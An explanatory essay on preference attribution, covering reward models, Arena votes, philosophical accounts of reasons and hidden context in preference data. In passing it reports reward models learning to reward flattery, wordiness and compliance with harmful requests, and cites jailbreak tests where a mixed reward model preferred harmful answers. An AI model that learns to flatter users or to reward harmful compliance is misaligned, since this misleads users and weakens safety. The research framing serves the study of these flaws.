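# Preference attribution: working out why a person chose one response over another

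## Choices between two responses and the models that predict them

Developers of AI assistants collect large numbers of human choices. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer stores the request, both responses and the choice as a preference pair. The pair does not include the reason for the choice. Preference attribution is working out that reason. Most work with these data instead aims to predict which response a person will choose, which is called preference prediction.

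A home baker asks an assistant why their bread sinks. Response A is longer than Response B. It opens with sympathy about the ruined loaf, uses a numbered list, and correctly says that the dough was left to rise too long. Response B is short and plain, and it makes one error by recommending more yeast, which would make the problem worse. The baker picks A. Most people who read both responses would have predicted that choice, but it is harder to say why the baker made it, because A has the advantage in length, warmth, formatting and accuracy.

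### How developers collect and use the choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on that training method, describes how preferences are usually collected. Annotators compare responses and mark a preference on a scale, such as a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which did not allow a tie. Developers commonly reduce the mark to one chosen and one rejected response before training, which discards much of this detail. Meta used the strength of each preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, after the benefit had shrunk. The choice shows only that the person liked one response better than the other, and both may be wrong.

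Members of the public supply choices too. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where anyone can compare language models for free, a visitor types a prompt and reads two answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which rules out a model's reputation as a reason for the choice but doesn't rule out any other reason.

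A few datasets include reasons. The annotators of *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from Nvidia, wrote about 100 words to justify each choice. Roughly half of their statements of preference contain the word "because", and the rest give no explanation. For PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, crowdworkers from many countries opened conversations with a prompt that up to four models answered, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. They then rated how much each of seven attributes, such as helpfulness and factuality, had mattered in their choice of the top answer (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026). Researchers can turn the answer scores into preference pairs by matching a higher-scored answer with a lower-scored one.

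Developers use the pairs mainly to train reward models, which learn to score the chosen response in each pair above the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then adjust a language model that can already follow instructions so that its responses earn higher scores. The assistant tends to produce more of whatever the reward model has learned to reward, including things nobody intended. Lambert warns that biases in people's choices pass easily into the finished model. His examples include preferences for wordiness, certain formatting habits, and answers that flatter or agree with the user, as well as "prefix bias", where the beginning of a response counts for too much.

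Arena uses its votes to rank models. Other researchers use preference pairs to tailor responses to the individual, with modest gains so far. On the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that information about the person improved the prediction of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone pooled together improved it by 1.11 points. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did get better predictions on another dataset, Community Alignment, by fitting separate weights for each annotator.

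### The Bradley–Terry model

Behind both the standard reward model and the Arena ranking is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the score can take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

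P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises toward 100% as A's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. The score of a single response therefore has no meaning by itself.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r, for a prompt and response together. Training lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the pairs, without using the person's reasons for choosing. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the model scores the two in the wrong order.

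The formula also has a linear form, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, that is, properties measurable in the text of a response, such as its length or the presence of a list:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters, so each feature contributes its weight times the gap between the responses on that feature. Suppose A leads B by one unit on each of five features, with weights of 0.5 for length, 0.3 for the list, 0.1 for the warm opening, 0.4 for naming the right cause and 0.2 for freedom from error. A's total lead is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that the person chooses A. Any other five weights with the same sum would give the same prediction, so the model can predict correctly with the wrong weights.

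Arena scores each model, not each response. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings in the same way, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, provided their answers do not differ in style. People prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so the fit includes a second term for differences in style. A version with this "style control" has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features among its reasons for using Bradley–Terry. Style control is a modest form of attribution, because it estimates how much of a model's success is associated with length and formatting and removes that part from the ranking.

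A single score per model does not always predict votes accurately. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores imply. Their explanation, drawn from choice theory, is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. The single scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and correcting them barely changes the leaderboard order. The finding matters more for attribution than for ranking, because it suggests that what people weigh depends partly on what the two texts have in common.

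Two other kinds of model write out their verdicts. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. One well-known prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to compare the answers briefly, ignore their length and order, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A generative reward model writes out reasons before giving its verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes how to get a score from such a model by taking the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the token that names A as the winner.

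The terms "LLM judge" and "generative reward model" overlap in practice, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats the LLM judge as the most common kind of generative reward model. The output of either includes a justification that looks like an attribution, but it may not be a good one. *Judging the Justification* (2026) starts from the observation that these models can reach the correct verdict with an unsound justification.

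### Predicting the choice and explaining it

The baker's choice of A is compatible with at least these reasons:

- A is longer, and the baker took length for thoroughness.
- The numbered list looked easier to follow with flour on one's hands.
- The warm opening put the baker in a good mood before the advice began.
- A named the right cause, and the baker recognized it from how the dough had behaved.
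- The baker knew that more yeast was bad advice, so that B lost the choice more than A won it.
- A came first on the screen.

The order of the responses may have influenced the choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the second response over the first by about 6–7%, which could be an effect of position or could have arisen because the better responses happened to be placed second. The person may also have had several of these reasons at once.

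For this pair, a preference prediction is an answer such as "A" or "A, with a probability of 82%". A preference attribution gives a reason for the choice, such as "because A named the right cause, and the list made no difference". That "because" can refer to what produced the choice or to the reason the baker would give to defend it, and the two may differ. A prediction is enough for forecasting more choices between responses like these, but not for acting on the choice or dealing with a different kind of pair.

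Suppose the baker comes back a week later and asks why their pizza dough tears. A developer who thinks the baker chose last week's response for its length would want a six-hundred-word answer, while one who thinks the baker chose it for its diagnosis would want two accurate sentences and might leave out the sympathy. The baker's choice on the bread question supports both explanations equally. A reward model can score several drafts and keep the best, but it will favor the features it happens to weight heavily, so the result still depends on a guess about the baker's reasons, and that guess is now hidden.

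Or suppose that a long, warm, neatly numbered answer wrongly blames the flour, while a two-line answer gets the cause right. A baker who chose A for its presentation will take the long answer, and a baker who chose A for its accuracy will take the short one, though their earlier choices are identical. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, see this as a basic difficulty in learning preferences from choices. The options usually differ in many ways at once, and the standard Bradley–Terry model treats all of the differences as equally plausible contributors. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice, and nobody supposes that the student wanted the name that comes earlier in the alphabet.

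More data would often solve this, provided the pairs were varied enough. A model that has seen many long wrong answers lose to short correct ones will adjust its weights. But there is seldom enough data from any one person. The PRISM participants held a median of six conversations each, and Chen and colleagues could estimate personal feature weights only poorly from so little, even though people differed stably in how much they cared about length.

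An audit of a reward model also needs attribution. A developer may know that the model matches people's choices on most pairs and still want to know which features it rewards. Movva and colleagues looked for features that go with being chosen, and found that Arena voters tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model that reproduced those votes would score well on prediction but teach an assistant to comply with harmful requests. After finding the pattern, the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, and safety on a standard test of reward models rose by 37% with no loss in general performance. They caution that their features correlate with people's choices and may not have caused them. That is a serious limitation when explaining the baker's choice, but it matters less for an audit, because a reward model can learn to reward a feature whether or not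 any person ever cared about it.

The literature has no settled name for the problem. Movva and colleagues, among others, describe it as explaining preferences or feedback data. Wojtowicz and colleagues borrow the term "inversion problem" from Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), who use it for any attempt to infer a state of mind from behaviour, which habits, impulses and noise make harder. Chen and colleagues write about stated and revealed preferences, and compare what people say matters to them with what they reward in their ratings. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure both outcome accuracy and rationale consistency. Outcome accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model picks the same response as the person, and rationale consistency is the share of the person's stated reasons that also appear in the model's own list of reasons.

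These names refer to somewhat different questions, and a result about one does not apply to another without further argument. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of disagreement between LLM judges, distinguishes perceiving a difference from giving it weight, a distinction that also applies to people. A second baker who picked B might have missed the error about yeast, or might have seen it and decided that a short answer was worth the risk.

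## What counts as the reason for a choice

The "reason" a person picks one response over another can mean any of five things, and researchers who study preference data switch between these meanings, often without saying so. If one researcher reports that people prefer long answers and another reports that people value thoroughness, they may be describing the same choices.

The reason for a choice can mean a feature of the text without which the person would have picked the other response. If a baker chose response A but would have chosen B had A lacked its numbered list, the list is the reason in this sense, even if the baker never thought about it.

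The reason for a choice can also mean a perceived attribute, which is a quality the reader sees in a response, whatever features gave that impression. The numbered list may have made A look like the work of someone who bakes for a living. The baker would then have chosen A for its expertise, without realizing that the numbering had influenced the choice.

The stated reason is what the person says when asked why they chose. When asked a minute later, this baker says that A was kind about the ruined loaf.

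The reason can also be a fact that would justify the choice, whether or not the person had it in mind. A's diagnosis is correct, and B's extra yeast would spoil the next loaf too. A friend who knows bread would defend the choice of A on those facts alone.

Finally, the reason can be the person's underlying goal, meaning what they wanted an answer for. This baker makes sandwiches for two children every morning and needs a loaf that holds together when sliced.

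All of this can be true of a single choice. The baker skimmed both answers, assumed an expert wrote the one with the list, never worked out which advice was right, and afterwards remembered the sympathy. A developer who wanted to please this baker next time would add lists, sound more professional, offer more sympathy, or check the facts, depending on which meaning of "reason" they used. A developer who knew about the sandwiches might suggest a recipe that tolerates a long rise, which neither response did.

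Philosophers of action make some of the same distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, and from explanatory reasons, which explain the action. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and his belief in it explains the killing. The same distinction can apply to a preference pair. If A had only looked accurate, its supposed accuracy would have been the baker's motivating reason, and the baker's belief in it would have explained the choice. "Because A was accurate" is therefore ambiguous, since it may be a claim about the text or about what the reader believed about the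 text. The entry doesn't count goals as motivating reasons, on the ground that a goal moves a person without being a consideration they respond to.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Even if the baker noticed that A had the right diagnosis and cared about it, the baker may have chosen A for another reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in 1963 in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the opening essay of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

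On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The attitude may be anything from a lifelong principle to a passing fancy. He calls the pair a primary reason. The baker, for example, wants advice that will fix the bread and believes that A contains it. Such a pair shows what favoured the action from the person's own point of view, but people hold many such pairs at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus can supply one. Both pairs make the trip reasonable, but he went for the haircut, not the soda. Davidson explains the difference by saying that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the action.

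If Davidson is right, a good justification for a choice may not be the reason the person made it. A reviewer can list A's merits accurately without showing that they are why the baker chose it. Davidson also thought that people can be wrong about which of their own reasons made them act, particularly when one is more pleasant to admit than another. In his example, a man who poisons Charles wants to spare him pain but also wants him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led him to do it.

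According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were convinced when Davidson's essay appeared that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden, for example, argued that a cause must be logically separate from its effect, and that a reason is not logically separate from the action it explains. Nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless they want to signal, so he thought that mentioning the want only describes the action more fully. Davidson replied that two things can be cause and effect even if their descriptions are logically linked. The encyclopedia's entry on action gives the example of sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still two separate things.

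A causal explanation can be true and still tell us little. Davidson compares "it dissolved because it was soluble" with an explanation that cites a crystal structure, which we can connect with dissolving only by experiment. "The baker chose A because it was the more appealing answer" is like the solubility explanation. "The baker chose A because of the numbered list" is more informative because it could turn out to be false.

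Philosophers who reject the causal view have since found other ways to identify the reason a person acted on. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that some of them answer Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal view on different grounds: people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if reasons could not cause anything. The dispute matters less for attribution because both sides can use the same test. In an example from one non-causal account, described in the encyclopedia's entry, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Health was her reason if she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit. A causal theorist can accept that conclusion and disagree only about what makes it true.

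On Davidson's view, someone can also explain a choice without being able to predict choices, the reverse of the case that reward models illustrate. Someone who watches a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if they can't say which blows will break which windows. An observer might likewise know why the baker chose A and have little idea what the baker will choose next. Predicting a choice requires knowing the strength of every competing consideration, and the one that stands out afterwards as the reason was often one of many at the time.

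### Why A rather than B

Explaining a preference pair means explaining why the person chose A rather than B, so the explanation depends on B as much as on A. Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates this with a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. India's failure to store enough food might explain that. Both are causes of the famine, but each explains only one of the two contrasts. Lipton's rule, in its simplest form, is to look for a cause that has no counterpart in the case used for comparison.

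A feature of the chosen response can explain the choice only if the other response differed in that respect. Responses A and B were both polite, in English, and about bread. The baker probably wouldn't have chosen A without those features, but they don't explain why the baker preferred it to B. A's warm opening may explain that, but it couldn't explain a preference for A over a third response that opened just as warmly. The reason for choosing the same response can therefore change with the alternative. An annotator's note that the chosen response was "clear and helpful" explains the choice only if the other response was less so.

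Lipton also gives a reason for asking why the baker chose A rather than B. If we ask only what would have been different had the baker not chosen A, there are too many possibilities: the baker might have closed the page, pressed "tie" or phoned a neighbour. Naming B narrows these down and holds fixed everything that A and B share, including similarities nobody has noticed. This is very useful with texts, since no one could list everything two answers have in common. Philosophers disagree about whether every scientific explanation is contrastive, and Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, argues that the disagreement is merely linguistic. A preference pair is contrastive in any case, because the person was asked to compare.

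Lipton leaves open what to say when several differences work together or against each other. He expects this to be common in real life, and it is nearly always the case with two responses of any length.

### Taking a difference away

A natural definition, close to the one applied to Mary's asparagus, is counterfactual. A difference between responses A and B is the reason a person chose A if they would not have chosen A had the two responses been alike in that one respect. This definition gives the right answer when only one difference affects the choice, but it has problems when several do.

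The linear formula shows the problem. In the earlier example, five features gave A a total lead of 1.5 and an 82% chance of being chosen. Removing length, which contributed 0.5 of that lead, lowers the probability to 73%. Removing the right diagnosis (0.4) lowers it to 75%, and removing the list (0.3) lowers it to 77%. No single removal makes B the likelier choice, so under the definition no feature was the reason for choosing A.

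Another option is to measure how much removing each difference lowers the probability. By this measure, length accounts for about 9 percentage points and the warm opening for fewer than 2. But the five drops add up to only 25 points, while removing all five differences at once lowers the probability from 82% to 50%, a drop of 32. The probability rises more slowly as A's lead grows, so a feature looks less important when the others already put A well ahead. Any method of dividing the credit needs a rule for the missing 7 points.

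Philosophers call a choice overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough alone. Suppose the right diagnosis would have persuaded the baker without the list, and the list would have done so without the diagnosis. Removing just one doesn't change the choice, but removing both changes it to B. Under the definition, neither counts as a reason, which is plainly wrong.

The obvious fix is to remove differences in combination, and to count one as a reason if removing it changes the choice once some of the others are gone. The list and the diagnosis both pass this test. But the test requires many comparisons, since five differences make 32 versions and ten make 1,024. It also misses an important distinction between the reasons a person acted on and those they could have acted on. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action*, a person vacuums early in the morning,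 knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may be acting on both reasons, or they may recognize both and act on only one. Similarly, the baker might have picked A at a glance because of the list, but would have read on and found the diagnosis if the list had not been there. The revised test would count both as reasons, even though only the list led to the choice. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the choice happened, for instance whether the baker had read as far as the diagnosis before pressing the button.

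Other differences matter only together. A long answer set out as a list is easy to follow, but a long answer without a list may be hard to read, and a list of two short items may look silly. If the baker liked A for being both long and set out as a list, then removing either the length or the list turns the choice to B. The reason was the combination, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two was the real reason, even though each passes the test and seems to be the whole reason. The linear formula, with separate weights for length and for the list, cannot express this. It needs a further term for the two together, and without that term neither weight describes anything the baker cared about.

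It also matters how an experimenter makes the responses alike. Taking the list out of A and putting one into B may give different results when features work in combination. Lipton's ideal is to compare a case with itself, changing only what we want to know about. But the baker has already read both responses and can't choose between them again as if for the first time, so experimenters usually have to show the edited version to other people, and the result is an average over those readers.

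Position on the screen raises a different difficulty, because it can pass the test even when it is only a cause of the choice and not a reason for it. Suppose the baker chose A because it came first, and would have chosen B if the two had changed places. Order made the difference, as it seems to have done for shoppers in a well-known experiment with stockings, but the baker saw nothing good in coming first. On Davidson's account, a reason has to show us something the person saw, or thought they saw, in the action, and position does not.

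Even a genuine reason can cause an action in the wrong way. Davidson's example, retold in the encyclopedia's *Action*, is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the man to fall, but he did not drop him on purpose. Similarly, a baker who is so excited to recognize the right diagnosis that a thumb slips onto A's button has not pressed it on purpose. On Davidson's view, then, causing a choice is necessary but not sufficient for being the reason for it.

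### Which causes are preferences

Every cause of a choice can help a model predict it, including an option's position and slips of the thumb, but a developer who wants to give people what they prefer has to leave some of these causes out. Deciding which ones to leave out is part of the inversion problem, the task of working back from behaviour to a state of mind. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, trace the problem to a mismatch between what an algorithm predicts and what its builders hope to learn, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgment.

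Their first example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the shelves. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has kept it in check by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the owner eats whatever Doritos are in the house, so it orders more of them, in larger bags. Its predictions are accurate, since the owner eats them all, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to and would not pay much to keep the pantry.

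The problem extends beyond temptation. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because the patient's true condition is rarely available. Some research suggests that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They may also commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a positive result after a run of negative ones. An algorithm that reproduces their diagnoses will reproduce these lapses too, though its buyers wanted only the expertise. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and say that developers typically don't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

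Their third example is an audit of Facebook in which two of the four authors took part. Facebook's Feed algorithm ranks posts from a user's existing friends by how likely the user is to engage with them. It ranked posts from friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts from friends of another religion lower in India. The pattern remained after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the posts, yet users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. A second algorithm, which suggests new friends, did not show the pattern. The authors attribute this difference to people choosing friends deliberately but scrolling through posts on autopilot.

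The evidence for that explanation varies in strength. The two algorithms differ in more than how carefully people use them, and users have an obvious motive to tell a surveyor that they value their friends equally. A laboratory experiment is more persuasive because it changed the conditions of choice directly. People using a simplified version of such a system seemed to show more bias when they had to choose under time pressure. Even so, treating the slower choice as the one that counts requires a further judgment.

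Kleinberg and colleagues make that judgment openly. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they doubt that anyone can measure "true preferences", or even say what the phrase means. Position on the screen is easy to classify by their standard. Search engines correct for it as a distortion, because people click on higher results even when lower ones would serve them better, and the correction has improved rankings. Length is harder to classify. On reflection, the baker would probably disown length as a reason if they took it for thoroughness and A was mostly padding, but would probably stand by it if the extra length explained how to tell when dough has risen enough. Arena's style control adjusts for padding and useful detail alike.

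Enough varied pairs could show that the baker gives weight to length as well as accuracy, but they couldn't show on their own whether the weight on length is a preference or a lapse. There are formal limits on how well we can tell the two apart from choices. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. They also suggest surveying a small sample of people carefully and using the answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. They concede that formal methods for doing this do not yet exist.

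Economists have an old reply to this argument, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on what they now call revealed preference. They hold that behaviour is the only firm evidence of what people want, which would mean that the owner of the pantry likes Doritos more than they admit. People can claim a preference without having to act on it, and an analyst who overrules a choice in the name of a hidden preference may only be substituting their own taste.

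The reply is correct when behaviour is itself the target. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that a company that only wants to maximize engagement faces no inversion problem, and the same is true of anyone who only wants to forecast votes on Arena. The reply is also strong when people choose repeatedly and find out how their choices turned out. A baker who has returned to one recipe every week for ten years has given better evidence about recipes than a questionnaire would. Habitual choices can be better than deliberate ones in a predictable setting that people have had time to learn.

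Most preference pairs come from a different setting. The baker chose once, between two unfamiliar texts, before trying either piece of advice. The Doritos owner showed a preference for small bags by buying them. Buying and snacking are both behaviour, so a rule of trusting behaviour can't settle which one shows the preference. Answering a survey and having second thoughts are behaviour too. Anyone who treats the click as the preference is choosing one piece of behaviour over the others, and needs an argument for that choice.

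### Evidence for each meaning

Which evidence is useful depends on what "reason" means. Goals are especially hard to infer from preference pairs, because the pairs include nothing that happened after the choice. If a baker chose between two answers about bread, for example, the pair doesn't show whether the bread rose or what the baker did with it. The person can often say what they wanted, and their later requests may reveal it.

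| Evidence | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| One recorded choice | None of the five without further assumptions |
| Many choices, with the features of each response measured | Features that go with being chosen, which may not have made the difference |
| A controlled edit, meaning a rewrite of a response meant to change one attribute and leave the rest alone | The feature that made the difference, usually as an average over many readers |
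| Readers' ratings of qualities such as helpfulness | The perceived attribute |
| The person's own explanation | The stated reason, and often the goal |
| An expert's check of both responses | The consideration that would justify the choice |
| A language model's explanation of someone's choice | A guess at any of the five, which needs other evidence to confirm it |
| Agreement between a model's reasons and the person's | The stated reason, because the comparison is with what the person said |

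## Why many explanations fit the same choices

Even a very large record of choices may not show why people made them. The features of the responses may vary together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. The record may mix people who chose for opposite reasons. The same behaviour can also come from one goal pursued sensibly or a different goal pursued badly. A method that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others.

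### Features that vary together

The argument that good predictions do not establish reasons has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the pairs that people judge, features tend to vary together. Longer responses may also be correct more often, for example.
2. A model's accuracy on pairs of that kind depends only on the total difference between the two scores.
3. An attribution depends on the separate weights that make up the total.
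4. Accuracy on pairs of that kind therefore does not settle the attribution.

The second premise follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the third from the definition of an attribution. The first is a claim about the data that can be false for a particular dataset, so the strength of the argument depends on the strength of the correlation.

Suppose that in every pair, response A is one unit longer and one unit more correct than response B, a difference of (1, 1). A model with weights of (2, 0) counts only length, one with weights of (0, 2) counts only correctness, and one with weights of (1, 1) counts both equally. All three give A a lead of 2, so they all predict that A will be chosen with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. They favor different responses only when the longer response is less correct.

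| Weights on length and correctness | Chance of choosing A when it is longer and more correct (1, 1) | Chance of choosing A when it is longer but less correct (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

No number of (1, 1) pairs could separate these models, because the probability of each choice is the same in every model. Any other weights that add up to 2 would fit the choices equally well, including (5, −3), which describes someone who strongly prefers longer answers and dislikes correct ones.

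Real datasets are less extreme, but a few exceptions don't help much. Suppose the more correct response is also the longer one in 95 pairs out of 100 and the shorter one in the other five. Suppose also that people care only about correctness and choose the more correct response 88% of the time. The best possible model then predicts 88% of their choices, and a model that counts only length predicts 84%. Most people who saw the 84% would think the length model was decent, even though it ignores correctness, the only thing these people cared about.

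The problem is much worse when the features are embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, each option was a list of 4,096 numbers, and each participant made 20 choices. Twenty pairs can constrain the weights in at most 20 directions, so the weights can change in at least 4,076 other directions without affecting the score difference in any pair. Unless some pairs duplicate others, some set of weights will fit any 20 choices perfectly, even choices made by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to so few choices is no evidence about the person.

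A fitting procedure still has to return one set of weights. Researchers commonly penalize large weights, so that the procedure returns the smallest set among those that predict equally well. For the (1, 1) pairs it returns the equal split, though nothing in the choices favours an equal split. The result also depends on the units. If the researcher measures length in units half as large, the same pairs differ by (2, 1), and the same rule assigns 1.6 of A's lead to length and only 0.4 to correctness, even though the person's reasons can't depend on the researcher's choice of units.

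Statisticians call this the difference between explaining and predicting. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, writes that researchers often confuse the two. In the fields she has in mind, they usually assume that a model built to explain causes must also predict well, which is the reverse of treating a predictive model as an explanation. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, lists economics and psychology among the fields that mostly explain, and natural language processing among those that mostly predict. Engineers who build reward models use a formula from the study of human comparisons. A psychologist might read a weight in such a model as the strength of a taste, but the engineers need it only to predict choices accurately.

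Economists who study choice have a measure of how well a model predicts that makes the gap easy to see. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes "completeness", the share of avoidable error that a model avoids:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of a naive rule − lowest possible error).

In the example with five exceptions in 100, tossing a coin is wrong 50% of the time, the best model 12% and the length-only model 16%. The length-only model is therefore about 90% complete, even though its explanation of every choice is wrong. Liang thinks a model that predicts imperfectly in many domains can be more valuable than one that is very accurate in a single domain, because people can apply what they learn from it to new settings. The length-only model doesn't carry over to new settings, since its predictions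 fail once long answers are no longer the correct ones.

### People with different reasons in one dataset

Completeness is more useful for checking whether the data are missing something. Liang notes that if a model is already close to the lowest error possible with the existing data and still makes many mistakes, a cleverer formula won't help, and the analyst has to measure something new. In preference data, the missing information is often who was choosing and for what purpose.

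Suppose 100 people compare long responses with short ones. Sixty always pick the longer response, and 40 always pick the shorter. A model fitted to the anonymous choices has to give the longer response a 60% chance, which corresponds to a weight of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Interpreting that weight as a mild preference for length would be wrong for everyone in the group, since each person always chooses the same way. The 60% prediction is still correct for someone drawn at random from the group, and more choices of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

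A different group, in which every person mildly likes length and picks the longer response 60% of the time, would produce the same anonymous record. Telling the groups apart requires two choices from the same person. In the divided group, everyone makes the same choice twice. In the mild group, 48% of people pick the longer response once and the shorter one once. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inferring values from behaviour, describe the same difficulty in election polls. If a candidate gains two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left. Polling different people each time can't distinguish between these cases.

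*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not among the model's inputs. Opposite tastes are one example. Hidden context can also be the person's identity, the instructions they were following, a fact available to them but not to the model, or a passing lapse of judgment. It can vary within one person, as with the baker who wants two lines while kneading and a full page on a Sunday afternoon, so pooling can mislead even when all the choices come from the same person.

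Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited choices and every pair of responses compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. This ranking rewards responses that win often and gives little weight to how much the outcome matters to the people choosing.

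One example is an assistant that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. If, for illustration, reading about the grant leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off, the average user gains 1.2 units. But four in five choices go against mentioning the grant, so the model learns to leave it out. The explanation "users prefer other content" fits the votes, but it describes the users' needs poorly.

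The ordering is correct if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons do not determine which response has the higher average benefit. An algorithm that receives only the winners can't recover how strongly anyone felt. This also limits attribution, because a weight of 0.41 on length might come from many people who care a little or from a small majority who care intensely.

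Their method detects the problem but does not identify its source. Their reward model gives each response a spread of possible scores, rather than the single score an ordinary reward model gives. From these spreads they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the response accounts for. The rest is due to hidden context. They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The data given to the model did not show which criterion applied to each pair. For one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and only 0.53 on the two together.

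The method detected that the combined data mixed two standards. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance what was hidden. The r² values also mean little except in comparison with each other. A second version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness half alone, the same figure that counted as a warning in the first version. When r² is low, researchers should go back and read the responses with the widest spreads, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend.

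The mixture affected which answers the reward model preferred. The researchers collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, and paired a harmful answer to each with a safe one. A model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts, and one trained on harmlessness alone preferred it for 4%. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred it for 25%, even though no annotator had used a standard that accepted a quarter of the harmful answers.

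Another approach is to state the context instead of leaving it hidden. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that human annotators often agree on only about 65% of pairs. Two people who ask why the sky is blue may want different answers, such as the physics or an explanation for a five-year-old. Their method first selects a context and then predicts the choice within it. They prove that the error in the predicted score difference is at most the error from predicting the choice in a given context plus the error from guessing the context wrongly.

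To test the prediction step, the researchers built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the better response. In one example, a student asks for a short essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and needs verified facts about food if it is for a nutrition class but the economics if it is for a business competition. A reward model picked the intended answer 51% of the time without the context, no better than chance, and 87% of the time with it. Real requests would probably be harder, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples and the researchers deliberately made the answers easy to judge once the context is known.

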